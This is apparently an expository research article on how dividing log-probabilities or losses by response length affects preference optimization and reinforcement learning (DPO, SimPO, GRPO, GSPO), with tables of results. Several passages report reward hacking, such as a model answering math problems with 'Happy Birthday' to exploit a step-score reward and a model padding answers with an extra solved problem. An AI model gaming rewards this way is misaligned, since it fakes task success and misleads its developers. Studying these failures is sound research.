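Adding good steps or splitting a good step doesn't raise the minimum score, because the worst step is still there. The minimum also stays within the range of the individual scores no matter how long the solution gets, whereas a sum can grow with every step. Cheng and colleagues credit this limit with making training more stable.

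| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Checked final answers only | 48.3% |
| Minimum step score only | 49.3% |
| Minimum step score, plus checked answers for a tenth of problems | 53.3% |

Training on the minimum alone matched training on checked answers for every problem. The further gain to 53.3% is less reliable because nearly all of it came from one short test. On the other four tests, the last three rows average 45.3%, 45.4% and 46.0%. However, the combination also came first with two other starting models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points. All these figures come from the best version saved during training, so they don't reflect the later failure of the run on step scores alone.

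It failed in the way the last row of the solution table suggests. An added step can lower a minimum but never raise it, so a policy gains by writing fewer steps. If each step has a 95% chance of passing, ten steps all pass 60% of the time and five steps all pass 77% of the time. From about round 270, the model replied to mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the reward model scored these replies highly. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model scoring each step only from what came before, so the score cannot reflect that no solution will follow. They saw this failure in every run that used step scores alone.

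Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this, since an empty reply cannot match the answer. But harmless repetition doesn't lower the minimum step score, and a repetitive solution can still reach the correct answer. In a run that combined both rewards and doubled the weight on step scores, long, repetitive solutions with correct answers first appeared at round 361, and training collapsed by round 365. Giving such solutions no credit for their correct answers helped little, because the model began repeating itself in different words, which the program that measured repetition did not detect.

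## Dividing a model's log-probability by length in preference optimization

Preference optimization scores a response by the log-probability the model itself gives it. That number depends heavily on length, so several widely used methods divide it by the number of tokens.

### How DPO scores a response

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training. The best policy for that objective has a known formula, and solving the formula for the reward gives

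r(y) = β·log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β·log Z

Here π(y) is the policy's probability of response y, π₀(y) is the reference model's, and β is the weight of the drift penalty. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt.

DPO also assumes that the chance of people preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that difference into a probability. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, training minimizes the loss

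−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β·log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

The loss falls when the policy raises the chosen response's probability, relative to the reference, by more than the rejected one's.

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implied reward is also a sum, with one log-ratio per token. If β = 0.1 and the policy gives every token a log-probability 0.05 higher than the reference does, the implied reward is 1.0 for a 200-token response and 0.5 for a 100-token one. Long responses also get larger updates because more tokens contribute, so they can dominate training.

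### SimPO and length-normalized DPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the sum with a mean and dropped the reference model. Their reward is

r(y) = (β/|y|)·log π(y)

where |y| is the number of tokens. They also added a margin, γ, so the loss becomes

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|)·log π(y⁺) − (β/|y⁻|)·log π(y⁻) − γ )

The margin trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one by at least a set amount. Omitting the reference model cut running time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%.

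Meng and colleagues also argue that mean log-probability more closely matches how a model generates text, because generation doesn't involve the reference model. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its implied reward, the rejected response had the higher mean log-probability.

Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and divides the DPO reward by length, which gives (β/|y|)·log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. It is closely related to SimPO. If m is the policy's mean log-probability per token and m₀ is the reference model's, the difference between the two rewards is

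β(m⁺ − m⁻) − β(m₀⁺ − m₀⁻)

The second term replaces SimPO's γ with a separate margin for each pair. This margin is larger when the reference model favoured the chosen response.

Dividing by length also changes what β means. Meng and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and from 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, because a mean log-probability is much smaller in magnitude than a sum. With β = 5 and division by length, each token has a weight of 0.1 in a 50-token response and 0.01 in a 500-token response. These weights are at opposite ends of DPO's usual range for β, so the longer response may drift further from the reference in total.

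SimPO can collapse when it reuses a setting from DPO. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) warns that this happens with β = 0.1 and three passes through the data. This is likely because the margin becomes unreachable. Even with a γ of 0.3, the smallest that Meng and colleagues used, the average token of the chosen response would have to be about 20 times as probable as that of the rejected one.

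### Padding a response with predictable text

Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, and the rejected answer has 100 tokens with an average of −1.2. Someone then adds 100 predictable tokens to the rejected answer, perhaps by restating the question or repeating an earlier sentence. Each added token has a log-probability of −0.1, or a probability of about 90%.

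| Answer | Tokens | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 200 | −180 | −0.90 |
| Rejected | 100 | −120 | −1.20 |
| Rejected, with padding | 200 | −130 | −0.65 |

The sum ranks the rejected answer first because it is shorter. The mean ranks the two original answers correctly, but it ranks the padded version of the rejected answer above both. Just 38 of the added tokens would have been enough to overtake the chosen answer.

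Padding a response can never raise its total log-probability, because no token has a log-probability above zero. If the total is divided by length, however, adding any token with a log-probability above the current average raises the score.

A reference model makes this padding much less effective because it also assigns the padding a high probability. Suppose it gives the chosen answer's tokens an average log-probability of −1.0, the rejected answer's tokens −1.1 and the padding −0.1. The mean log-ratios are then +0.1 for the chosen answer and −0.1 for the rejected one. The padding adds 100 tokens with a log-ratio of zero, which moves the rejected answer's mean to −0.05. Adding more such tokens would bring the mean closer to zero but couldn't make it positive. To push it above zero, the padding would have to be text that the policy assigns a higher probability than the reference does, such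 as a stock phrase the policy learned in training.

In preference optimization, though, the label determines which answer is preferred, whatever the scores are, and training pushes the scores to agree with it. A higher score therefore doesn't act as a reward. With SimPO at β = 2 and γ = 1, the update weight is 0.60 for the pair without padding and 0.82 for the pair with padding, so the model is trained harder against the padded answer. Padding helps a response only if the mean log-probability helps decide which response wins, for example as a reward in reinforcement learning.

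### The evidence for dividing

Meng and colleagues removed the division and the margin in turn from SimPO, using two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral. The base version had only had supervised training on open data, while the instruct version was a finished chat model. The table gives win rates on two chat tests, the first of them adjusted for length:

| Training | Base: AlpacaEval 2 | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
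|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| SimPO without the division | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |

Removing the division by length from SimPO hurt performance the most and led to long, repetitive answers. It also raised the rank correlation between length and mean log-probability from 0.34 to 0.82 on responses held out from training. The correlation with DPO was 0.59.

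Using a summed log-probability produces long responses, even though the sum favours short ones, because training makes the largest updates on pairs the model ranks wrongly. In the example above, the longer chosen answer starts 60 points behind, so training has to raise its probability a great deal. When the chosen answer is the shorter one, it starts ahead and there is little left to learn. Over many pairs, the model learns to make long text probable.

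Even with the division, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were up to 26% longer than DPO's, though they were shorter in one of the four settings. Meng and colleagues say SimPO's length-adjusted win rate was higher than its raw win rate, which they take as a sign that it barely exploited length. The adjusted rate was higher in three settings, but on Mistral-Instruct it was 32.1%, below the raw rate of 34.8%.

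The test also makes division look more important than it generally is, because SimPO has no reference model to offset length. When Meng and colleagues added the division to DPO, it clearly helped only on Mistral-Base, where the training data had a length bias. *AlphaDPO* (2024) repeated the test and got a milder result. Even without the division, SimPO beat DPO on the length-adjusted win rate in three of four settings, in one of them by 30.5% to 20.3%.

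### Later comparisons

Later work supports dividing by length more clearly than it supports SimPO. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on training a family of open models, compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO on an early version. Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting model overall, so the institute adopted it. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) started from one of those models and found that SimPO raised the average score over 11 tests from 57.2 to 62.4, while DPO raised it to 63.4 on the same data.

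The effect of length normalization on answer length depends on tuning. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) compared the lengths of answers from many training runs. At their best settings, SimPO and length-normalized DPO both wrote shorter answers than DPO, and SimPO's were the shortest. This advantage shrank as the comparison included worse settings, and among the best quarter of runs, length-normalized DPO produced more very long answers than DPO.

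*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) gives some tokens more weight than others, and found that adding division by length to this method significantly lowered its scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper attributes this to the model maximizing its average reward per token at the expense of the total. It also notes that the division lowers the effective β, so the drop may partly reflect a weaker constraint to stay close to the reference model.

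Developers still use the division in 2026, mostly in the version with a reference model. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe a small mathematics model trained partly with one pass of length-normalized DPO with β = 5. They divided by length to keep the preference signal from favouring either longer or shorter responses. A large Qwen3 model had written the chosen responses and a very small one the rejected ones, so the model being trained did not affect their lengths.

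The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) uses a family of length-normalized losses for Liquid AI's models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, also divides log-probability by length in training. It calls the DPO objective "inherently length-normalized", which is true of the version it used but not of the original.

Two proposals from 2026 keep the division and change something else:

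- *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has a version that takes the difference between the mean log-ratios, subtracts a margin based on how strong the preference was, and divides the result by an estimate of uncertainty. This second divisor is frozen before the policy trains, so the policy can't change it.
- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses a different weakness. A loss based on a difference can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The method penalizes any change in the pair's combined probability. It uses length-normalized probabilities for this, because raw ones shrink exponentially with length and would make the penalty less stable.

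### Failures that do not come from the divisor

Two analyses of how SimPO fails might seem to show the divisor being gamed, but both point to other causes.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, reduced the problem to a model that picks one of three options, so length has no effect. The data contain many comparisons involving a good option but very few involving a bad one. If the good option's reward is higher by 1, the usual model of preferences predicts that people will still pick the bad one about 27% of the time. If they do so in the only comparison that includes the bad option, the policy can learn to favour it.

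They proved that SimPO, DPO and IPO (a DPO variant meant to reduce overfitting) can all fail this way. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, each has at least a 10% chance of producing a policy that scores more than 0.15 below the best available one. More data of the same kind does not remove the risk. DPO and IPO keep a reference model and do not divide by length, so the thin data must be the cause.

The proposed remedy, POWER, keeps the division by length and adds a term that raises the mean log-probability of chosen responses, which favours options that appear often in the data. Dividing by length also improves the theoretical guarantee, because the bound on how far the policy can fall short then grows with the logarithm of response length instead of in proportion to length. In a test on a small dataset, POWER reached a length-adjusted win rate of 29.6%, compared with 25.4% for SimPO.

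Çağatan and Akgün (2025) showed in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that SimPO's reward follows from the same algebra as DPO's if a bonus for entropy (randomness in the policy's choices) replaces the penalty for drifting from a reference model. The algebra gives a plain sum of log-probabilities, and dividing by length and including a margin are practical additions.

They then ran the matching form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new responses throughout training. Each response earned

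R(y) − (β/|y|)·log π(y)

where R is a learned reward model's score. The second term is the entropy bonus, and it is larger for less probable text. Without the division, a model could collect more of the bonus just by writing more, so the division was there to prevent gaming through length.

Training was still unstable. At a learning rate that worked well with a drift penalty, models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all over-optimized, meaning that they increased the reward at the expense of summary quality. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still did so at a twentieth of that rate. Çağatan and Akgün attribute this to the missing reference model. A drift penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which limits the drift. The entropy bonus grows as the policy's responses become less probable, so nothing limits the drift. They ran each setting only once, on a single summarization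 task, and did not test SimPO itself in this way.

In a check closer to the padding example, Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the bonus, so that each response earned extra reward for a *high* mean log-probability. Predictable padding would raise the total reward as long as R fell by less than the bonus rose. The 1-billion-parameter model trained stably and wrote competitive summaries. The 2.8-billion-parameter model either stopped improving or over-optimized, depending on β, which they also attribute to drift. The smaller model's success shows that rewarding mean log-probability does not always lead to collapse.

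### When the model writes its own pairs

In offline training, the preference pairs are collected beforehand, so the model can't change the lengths of the responses, even if it wrote them itself. For the instruct models, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model and had a separate reward model pick the best and worst. They did this only once, so the model could not adapt the responses to what training rewarded.

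If the developer draws new pairs after each round, changes in the length of the model's answers carry over into the next round's training data. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with ordinary DPO, which doesn't divide by length. By the third round, its answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition. Its length-adjusted win rate was 12%, far below its raw win rate. Adding a length penalty prevented most of the growth. A reward model ranked the responses in each round, so its bias toward longer responses may have caused some of the problem.

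That experiment shows that a model's outputs can grow uncontrollably long over repeated rounds, but not that dividing by length causes it. *SelfCite* (2025), which trains models to cite the text their statements come from, did run SimPO for three rounds with new pairs each time. Performance kept improving, with the largest gain in the first round. That is mild evidence against rapid gaming, though three rounds of 2,000 examples leave little opportunity for it.

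Repeated rounds of SimPO or length-normalized DPO could still encourage padding if the developer used the model's own mean log-probability to choose the better response. Padded responses would win, and the next round would reinforce them. An outside judge would prevent this unless it also favored padding.

The other route works even with a good judge. Because the loss divides by length, it pushes down each token of a long rejected response less than each token of a short one. The same thing happens in reinforcement learning when developers average the training loss by response. Bad answers could therefore grow longer. But the loss also pushes up each token of a long chosen response less, so whether responses grow longer overall depends on the data.

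Both routes are predictions. There seems to be no published experiment that trains with either method over many rounds and measures whether predictable text builds up.

### Rewards for average confidence

The closest thing to an observed case comes from reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics problems without an answer key. The reward was "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from treating every token as equally likely, averaged over the response. Self-certainty differs from mean log-probability, but both rise when a response gains tokens the model is unusually sure of.

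When a frozen copy of the starting model calculated the reward, the policy learned, starting around step 100, to add a second problem and its solution to the end of its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Like the 100 predictable tokens in the worked example, the solved problem raised the average without improving the answer.

This did not happen when the model being trained calculated its own self-certainty, so that the scorer changed along with the policy. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing scorer. In the main experiments, which scored responses this way, the model performed nearly as well as one trained on correct answers. A model that controls the divisor therefore does not always pad its responses.

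Gaming an average can also make responses shorter. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on programming problems with several rewards based on certainty. By step 100, these rewards had shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while an ordinary reward had shortened them to about 5,300. The certainty rewards also raised the share of repeated text from 0.1% to between 1.7% and 3.0%, and the models lost most of the reasoning that hard problems need.

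A model can raise its average certainty per token by adding text it is sure of or by cutting text it is unsure of, and it is often unsure of difficult reasoning. A developer who checked only for longer responses would have caught the added mathematics problems but missed the lost reasoning.

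## Dividing the training loss by length in reinforcement learning

A developer can leave the reward undivided and still bring length into training, by dividing the update that follows from the reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does this. The Chinese company DeepSeek published it in 2024 and later used it to train its reasoning model R1. For each question, the policy writes a group of G responses, and each response o earns a reward R. GRPO then maximizes

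(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) · Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ·Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ)·Aᵢ )

where the advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The inner sum runs over the tokens of response i, and |oᵢ| is the number of those tokens. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. It starts at 1, and clipping removes the incentive to push it far from 1, which limits how much one batch of responses can change the policy. All tokens in a response have the same advantage.

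The formula therefore has two divisors, the length of the response and the spread of the group's rewards. The policy's own behaviour determines both.

### What the length divisor encourages

Suppose right answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and half the answers in the group are right. The advantages are then +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The table shows each token's share of the advantage under GRPO's sequence averaging and under a fixed divisor of 1,000.

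| Response | Divided by its own length | Divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |

As in the earlier example, GRPO discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. It also encourages the short right answer ten times as strongly per token as the long one. With the fixed divisor, the weight per token is the same size in all four responses, and only its sign differs.

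Dividing every token's term by |o| has the same effect as dividing the response's advantage by |o|, so the policy trains as if its reward were A/|o|. By that measure, a wrong answer improves by getting longer, from −0.01 to −0.001 in the table. Nobody chose this ratio as the goal, and it is not logged. Lengthening wrong answers isn't gaming in the strict sense, because no measured score rises. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so a developer watching the reward would see nothing odd.

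### Taking both divisors out

The derivation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* starts from the ordinary goal of raising the expected reward. The direction of change that raises it fastest, called the policy gradient, is the average over responses of

(R − b) · Σₜ ∇log π(oₜ)

where ∇log π(oₜ) is the direction that makes token oₜ more likely, and b is a baseline. Subtracting b makes no difference on average. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so a constant reward for every one of them produces pushes that cancel. If b is the group's average reward, the expression is GRPO's update without either divisor. Nothing in the derivation calls for dividing by length or by the spread.

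PPO, the algorithm GRPO builds on, has no length divisor in its formula, but the researchers found one in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. This mismatch predates GRPO. They suspect the divisor came from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length. Averaging over a block is harmless because it divides by a constant, but responses vary in length, so averaging over each response divides by a number that varies too.

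Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), drops the spread and replaces the length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. They compared the two by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. With both, answers got longer as the reward rose, but only GRPO's answers kept growing once the reward began to level off. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

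DeepSeek had reported that its model R1-Zero wrote ever longer responses during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. The comparison suggests that some of the growth may have come from dividing the loss by length. It doesn't show how much, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the spread of rewards, which could affect length by changing which questions dominate training.

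### How much longer wrong answers get

If all the responses to a question have the same length, dividing by length is the same as dividing by a constant. The size of the effect should therefore depend on how much length varies among responses to the same question.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) found this pattern in two small models. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the standard deviation of length among responses to the same question was 1.10 times the average length. Training it with sequence averaging was unstable, and wrong answers tended to be much longer than right ones. The other model had already learned to imitate R1's long reasoning. Its standard deviation was only 0.45 times the average, and it trained stably. A second method that divides by each response's length behaved like sequence averaging on both models.

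Nohara and colleagues also tried a published method for shortening answers, which samples 16 responses and trains only on the 8 shortest. Answers ended up longer with the method than without it. They suggest this probably happened because long wrong answers were left out of training and so received no penalty. Sequence averaging also weakens the penalty on long wrong answers, but doesn't remove it.

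In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, the model's wrong answers got shorter at first and then much longer. The same happened with a simpler method that raised the probability of right answers and lowered the probability of wrong ones. Wrong answers did not lengthen in this way when the researchers trained the model only on right answers.

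That fits the theory, but it has weaknesses as evidence about the divisor. Right answers should also have become shorter, but they stayed the same length or grew slightly. GRPO solved 71% of the test puzzles, compared with 54% for training on right answers only, so its remaining failures were probably on harder puzzles, which may take more tokens whatever the divisor. No run removed the division, so training on wrong answers might also lengthen them for some other reason.

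*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (2025), by Mu, Zeng and colleagues, provides a further hint. They trained models with GRPO on only the right responses or only the wrong ones, then tested them with answers limited to 8,192 tokens. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the limit lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 5.3 points after training on wrong responses and by 3.8 after training on right ones. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the drops were 3.9 and 1.3 points. Longer answers from the models trained on wrong responses would explain their larger drops. Mu and colleagues instead attribute the difference to right responses helping a model fit its training conditions, which included the same limit.

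The smallest measured effect is in *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where GRPO's wrong answers grew by 14 tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested their own method, which keeps GRPO's length divisor but draws its training responses from a modified, more varied version of the policy. With this method, wrong answers averaged 282 tokens, almost the same as in the reference model, and right answers fell from 212 tokens to 204. So the divisor doesn't always make wrong answers longer, even when nobody corrects for it.

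### Dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question's responses, which changes how much each question counts. If rewards are 1 or 0 and a fraction p of the responses are right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when half the responses are right and shrinks towards zero for very easy or very hard questions.

| Right answers out of 16 | Standard deviation | Average size of advantage, undivided | Average size, divided |
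|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 12 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 1 or 15 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the division, a question that the policy solves once in 16 attempts gets 23% as much weight as one it solves half the time. With the division, it gets 48% as much. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias and describes questions with a small spread as getting higher weights. The division raises their weights, but they still get less weight than a question the policy solves half the time.

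The change is larger for a single response. When only one answer out of 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87, compared with 0.94 without the division. When only one is wrong, its advantage is −3.87. Training therefore strongly reinforces a lucky guess on a very hard question and strongly discourages a correct answer that the checker wrongly rejects on an easy one.

The extra weight may be justified, because rare successes on hard questions may teach the policy the most. But it makes some questions matter more than others, without the developer deliberately choosing which. The weights also change during training, because the policy's success rate determines the spread.

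A model learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward, with or without the division. Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets and found a mix of right and wrong responses for only 46.9% of problems in one set and 27.1% in the other. To make use of the problems a model always solved, they added a score for relative brevity, which shortened reasoning without lowering overall performance. When the rewards differ only by a brevity bonus, dividing by their spread magnifies even a tiny bonus, as it magnified the share of right steps in the ScalePRM runs.

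### Averaging over all tokens

Many developers have replaced sequence averaging with token averaging. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO from 2025, adds up the loss terms for all tokens in the group and divides once by the total number of tokens. Each token's advantage then has the same weight regardless of the length of its response, so a long wrong answer no longer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

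Token averaging has a different problem, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Balanced Aggregation*. GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the responses in a group, but they sum to zero over the tokens only if right and wrong answers have the same average length.

Suppose eight right answers have 200 tokens each and eight wrong ones have 600. With sequence averaging, the right answers contribute +0.5 to the total and the wrong ones −0.5. With token averaging, the right answers make up 1,600 of the 6,400 tokens, so they contribute +0.25 and the wrong ones −0.75. Training then puts three times as much weight on discouraging wrong answers as on encouraging right ones. In Huang and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where wrong answers were longer, the training loss stayed well above zero under token averaging and hovered around zero under sequence averaging.

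Huang and colleagues call this imbalance a bias, but the ordinary policy gradient has it too. Dr. GRPO, which they group with token averaging, divides by a constant and so produces the same three-to-one split. The excess discouragement cancels out over many batches, for the same reason a baseline does, but not within a single batch, so updates become noisier. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes Dr. GRPO as accepting higher gradient variance in exchange for less bias.

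Their remedy, balanced aggregation, averages the loss over all tokens in correct answers and separately over all tokens in wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set. In the example, this restores the split of +0.5 and −0.5 without making every response count equally. They compared the three rules on two models and two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. The table gives average accuracy over six tests, first at its peak and then at the end of training.

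| Training set and model | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Balanced aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8% → 34.5% | 36.0% → 33.6% | 36.3% → 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5% → 44.8% | 48.8% → 43.6% | 49.3% → 47.0% |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1% → 31.7% | 35.4% → 32.9% | 34.2% → 33.2% |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1% → 46.1% | 48.4% → 43.5% | 48.8% → 46.4% |

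Token averaging lost the most accuracy from its peak to the end of training in all four settings, as one would expect if it makes updates noisier. Balanced aggregation finished first in three of the four, though by only 0.3 points in two of those.

Huang and colleagues expected token averaging to do better when answer lengths vary widely but right and wrong answers are similar in length, and sequence averaging to do better in the opposite case. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was closer to the first case and Qwen3-1.7B to the second. The prediction holds in six of the table's eight comparisons of the two rules, though some of the comparisons are very close.

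Balanced aggregation also restores some of the original discount. If a group contains only one wrong answer, the average over wrong answers divides by that answer's length, just as sequence averaging does.

### GSPO and collapsing length

Dividing by length can also make answers shorter, as it did with GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), another descendant of GRPO.

GSPO's inventors wanted to stabilize the training of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Token-level ratios fluctuate a lot in these models, so GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response:

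s = ( π(o)/π_old(o) )^(1/|o|)

It then maximizes the average of min(s·A, clip(s)·A) over the group. The exponent 1/|o| in s has the same effect as putting 1/|o| in front of a sum. The gradient of s is s · (1/|o|) · Σₜ ∇log π(oₜ), so each token's share of the advantage again shrinks as the response gets longer.

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, researchers at the Chinese company Meituan trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with GRPO and with GSPO under otherwise identical settings. Answers grew longer with GRPO and steadily shorter with GSPO. The researchers attribute the difference to clipping. GSPO clips whole responses, so it discards far more tokens than GRPO, and the usual settings leave more room for probabilities to rise than to fall. As a result, clipping removes more wrong responses than right ones from the update. Right responses then dominate the update,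 and among those, dividing the loss by length favours the shorter ones.

Their fix, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the 1/|o| in the gradient. Since nothing else in the objective changes, this isolates the length divisor better than the comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO does. The collapse disappeared, and accuracy rose:

| Model and tests | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
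| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, four mathematics tests | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 59.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, six visual reasoning tests | 43.6% | 45.6% |

For the first model, answers to validation questions averaged 3,940 tokens with LUSPO and 2,611 with GSPO. For the second, they averaged 11,014 with LUSPO and 6,757 with GSPO. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain, but LUSPO's advantage appears with all three models.

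Answer length also depended on the training questions. The vision-language model's answers collapsed in length when it trained on mostly visual science questions, but grew when the researchers added harder mathematics problems, even with GSPO. Longer reasoning presumably earned enough extra reward on those problems to outweigh the effect of the divisor.

Answers can also shrink without a per-response divisor, so a drop in length doesn't prove that the averaging rule is the cause. Nohara and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DAPO's default batch sizes, which give 16 updates per batch of responses, and both length and accuracy began to fall. With one update per batch, length grew steadily and accuracy stayed stable.

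*ReSPO* (2026) identifies a second effect of GSPO's exponent, which LUSPO leaves in place. The ratio is supposed to correct for responses coming from a slightly older policy. Suppose the new policy gives every token a log-probability 0.01 higher than the old one did. A 100-token response is then about 2.7 times as likely as before, and a 1,000-token response is about 22,000 times as likely. GSPO gives both a ratio of 1.01. This keeps the updates from exploding but makes the strength of the correction depend on length. *ReSPO* instead applies one fixed function to the full ratio, which also limits extreme values but uses the same rule for all lengths.

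### Which average favours long answers

Practical guides disagree about which kind of averaging causes the length bias. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, writes that token averaging "quietly rewards length independent of correctness" and that sequence averaging removes the bias. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* attributes the bias to sequence averaging. Both present Dr. GRPO as the fix for the bias they describe, so they can't both be right.

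If the current policy wrote the responses and the developer makes one update per batch, every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Each response then contributes its weight per token times the gradient of its whole log-probability to the policy gradient, and on average such updates raise the expected weight. One can therefore find out which lengths an averaging rule favours by holding the reward constant and checking how the weight changes with length.

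Take a group of 16 responses of equal length, and let one wrong answer double in length without becoming any more correct. Its penalty per token changes as follows:

| Rule | Penalty per token, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | 0.50 |
| Token averaging over the group | 0.94 |
| Balanced aggregation, 8 wrong answers | 0.89 |
| Balanced aggregation, 1 wrong answer | 0.50 |
| Fixed divisor | 1.00 |

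When an answer doubles in length, sequence averaging and token averaging each reduce the encouragement for a right answer by the same share as the penalty for a wrong one. Sequence averaging therefore favours long wrong answers and short right ones. Token averaging does the same, but very weakly, because one response contributes only a small part of the total token count. The effect weakens as the average covers more responses, and with a single response the two rules are identical. Dividing by a fixed number introduces no length bias.

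A long response has more influence on the update under token averaging, as Verma says and as Lambert's textbook also notes about a constant divisor. But that influence raises the response's probability if the response is right and lowers it if it is wrong, so it doesn't reward length. Verma's description of long wrong answers spreading their penalty thinly over many tokens fits sequence averaging instead.

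Switching from sequence averaging to token averaging can make answers longer or shorter. Dividing each answer's loss by its length pushes the model to shorten right answers and lengthen wrong ones. Token averaging removes both pressures, so its effect on average length depends on which was stronger. In GSPO, clipping had left mostly right answers in the update, and removing the division by length made answers longer. With GRPO, removing it made answers shorter, mainly because wrong answers stopped growing.

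GRPO's advantages give right and wrong answers equal total weight on each question, whatever the success rate. If wrong answers still change more in length, it may be because they have more room to. A right answer can shrink only until it loses a necessary step, while a wrong one can grow to the token limit.

Dividing the loss by length can affect what an output contains as well as how wordy it is. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images, where a longer output means more objects found. Early in training, short lists were more likely to earn a positive advantage, and sequence averaging gave each token in them extra weight. According to the paper's analysis, this would push the model to report fewer objects. The developers divided by Dr. GRPO's constant instead.

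Removing the length preference from the update doesn't stop answers from getting longer, because the policy will still write more if longer answers are more often right. It may also write more than it needs to. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with token averaging and no length penalty, and its answers to AIME 2024 problems averaged over 12,000 tokens and were right 19.5% of the time. The best run with a length penalty got 24.7% right using about 6,600 tokens.

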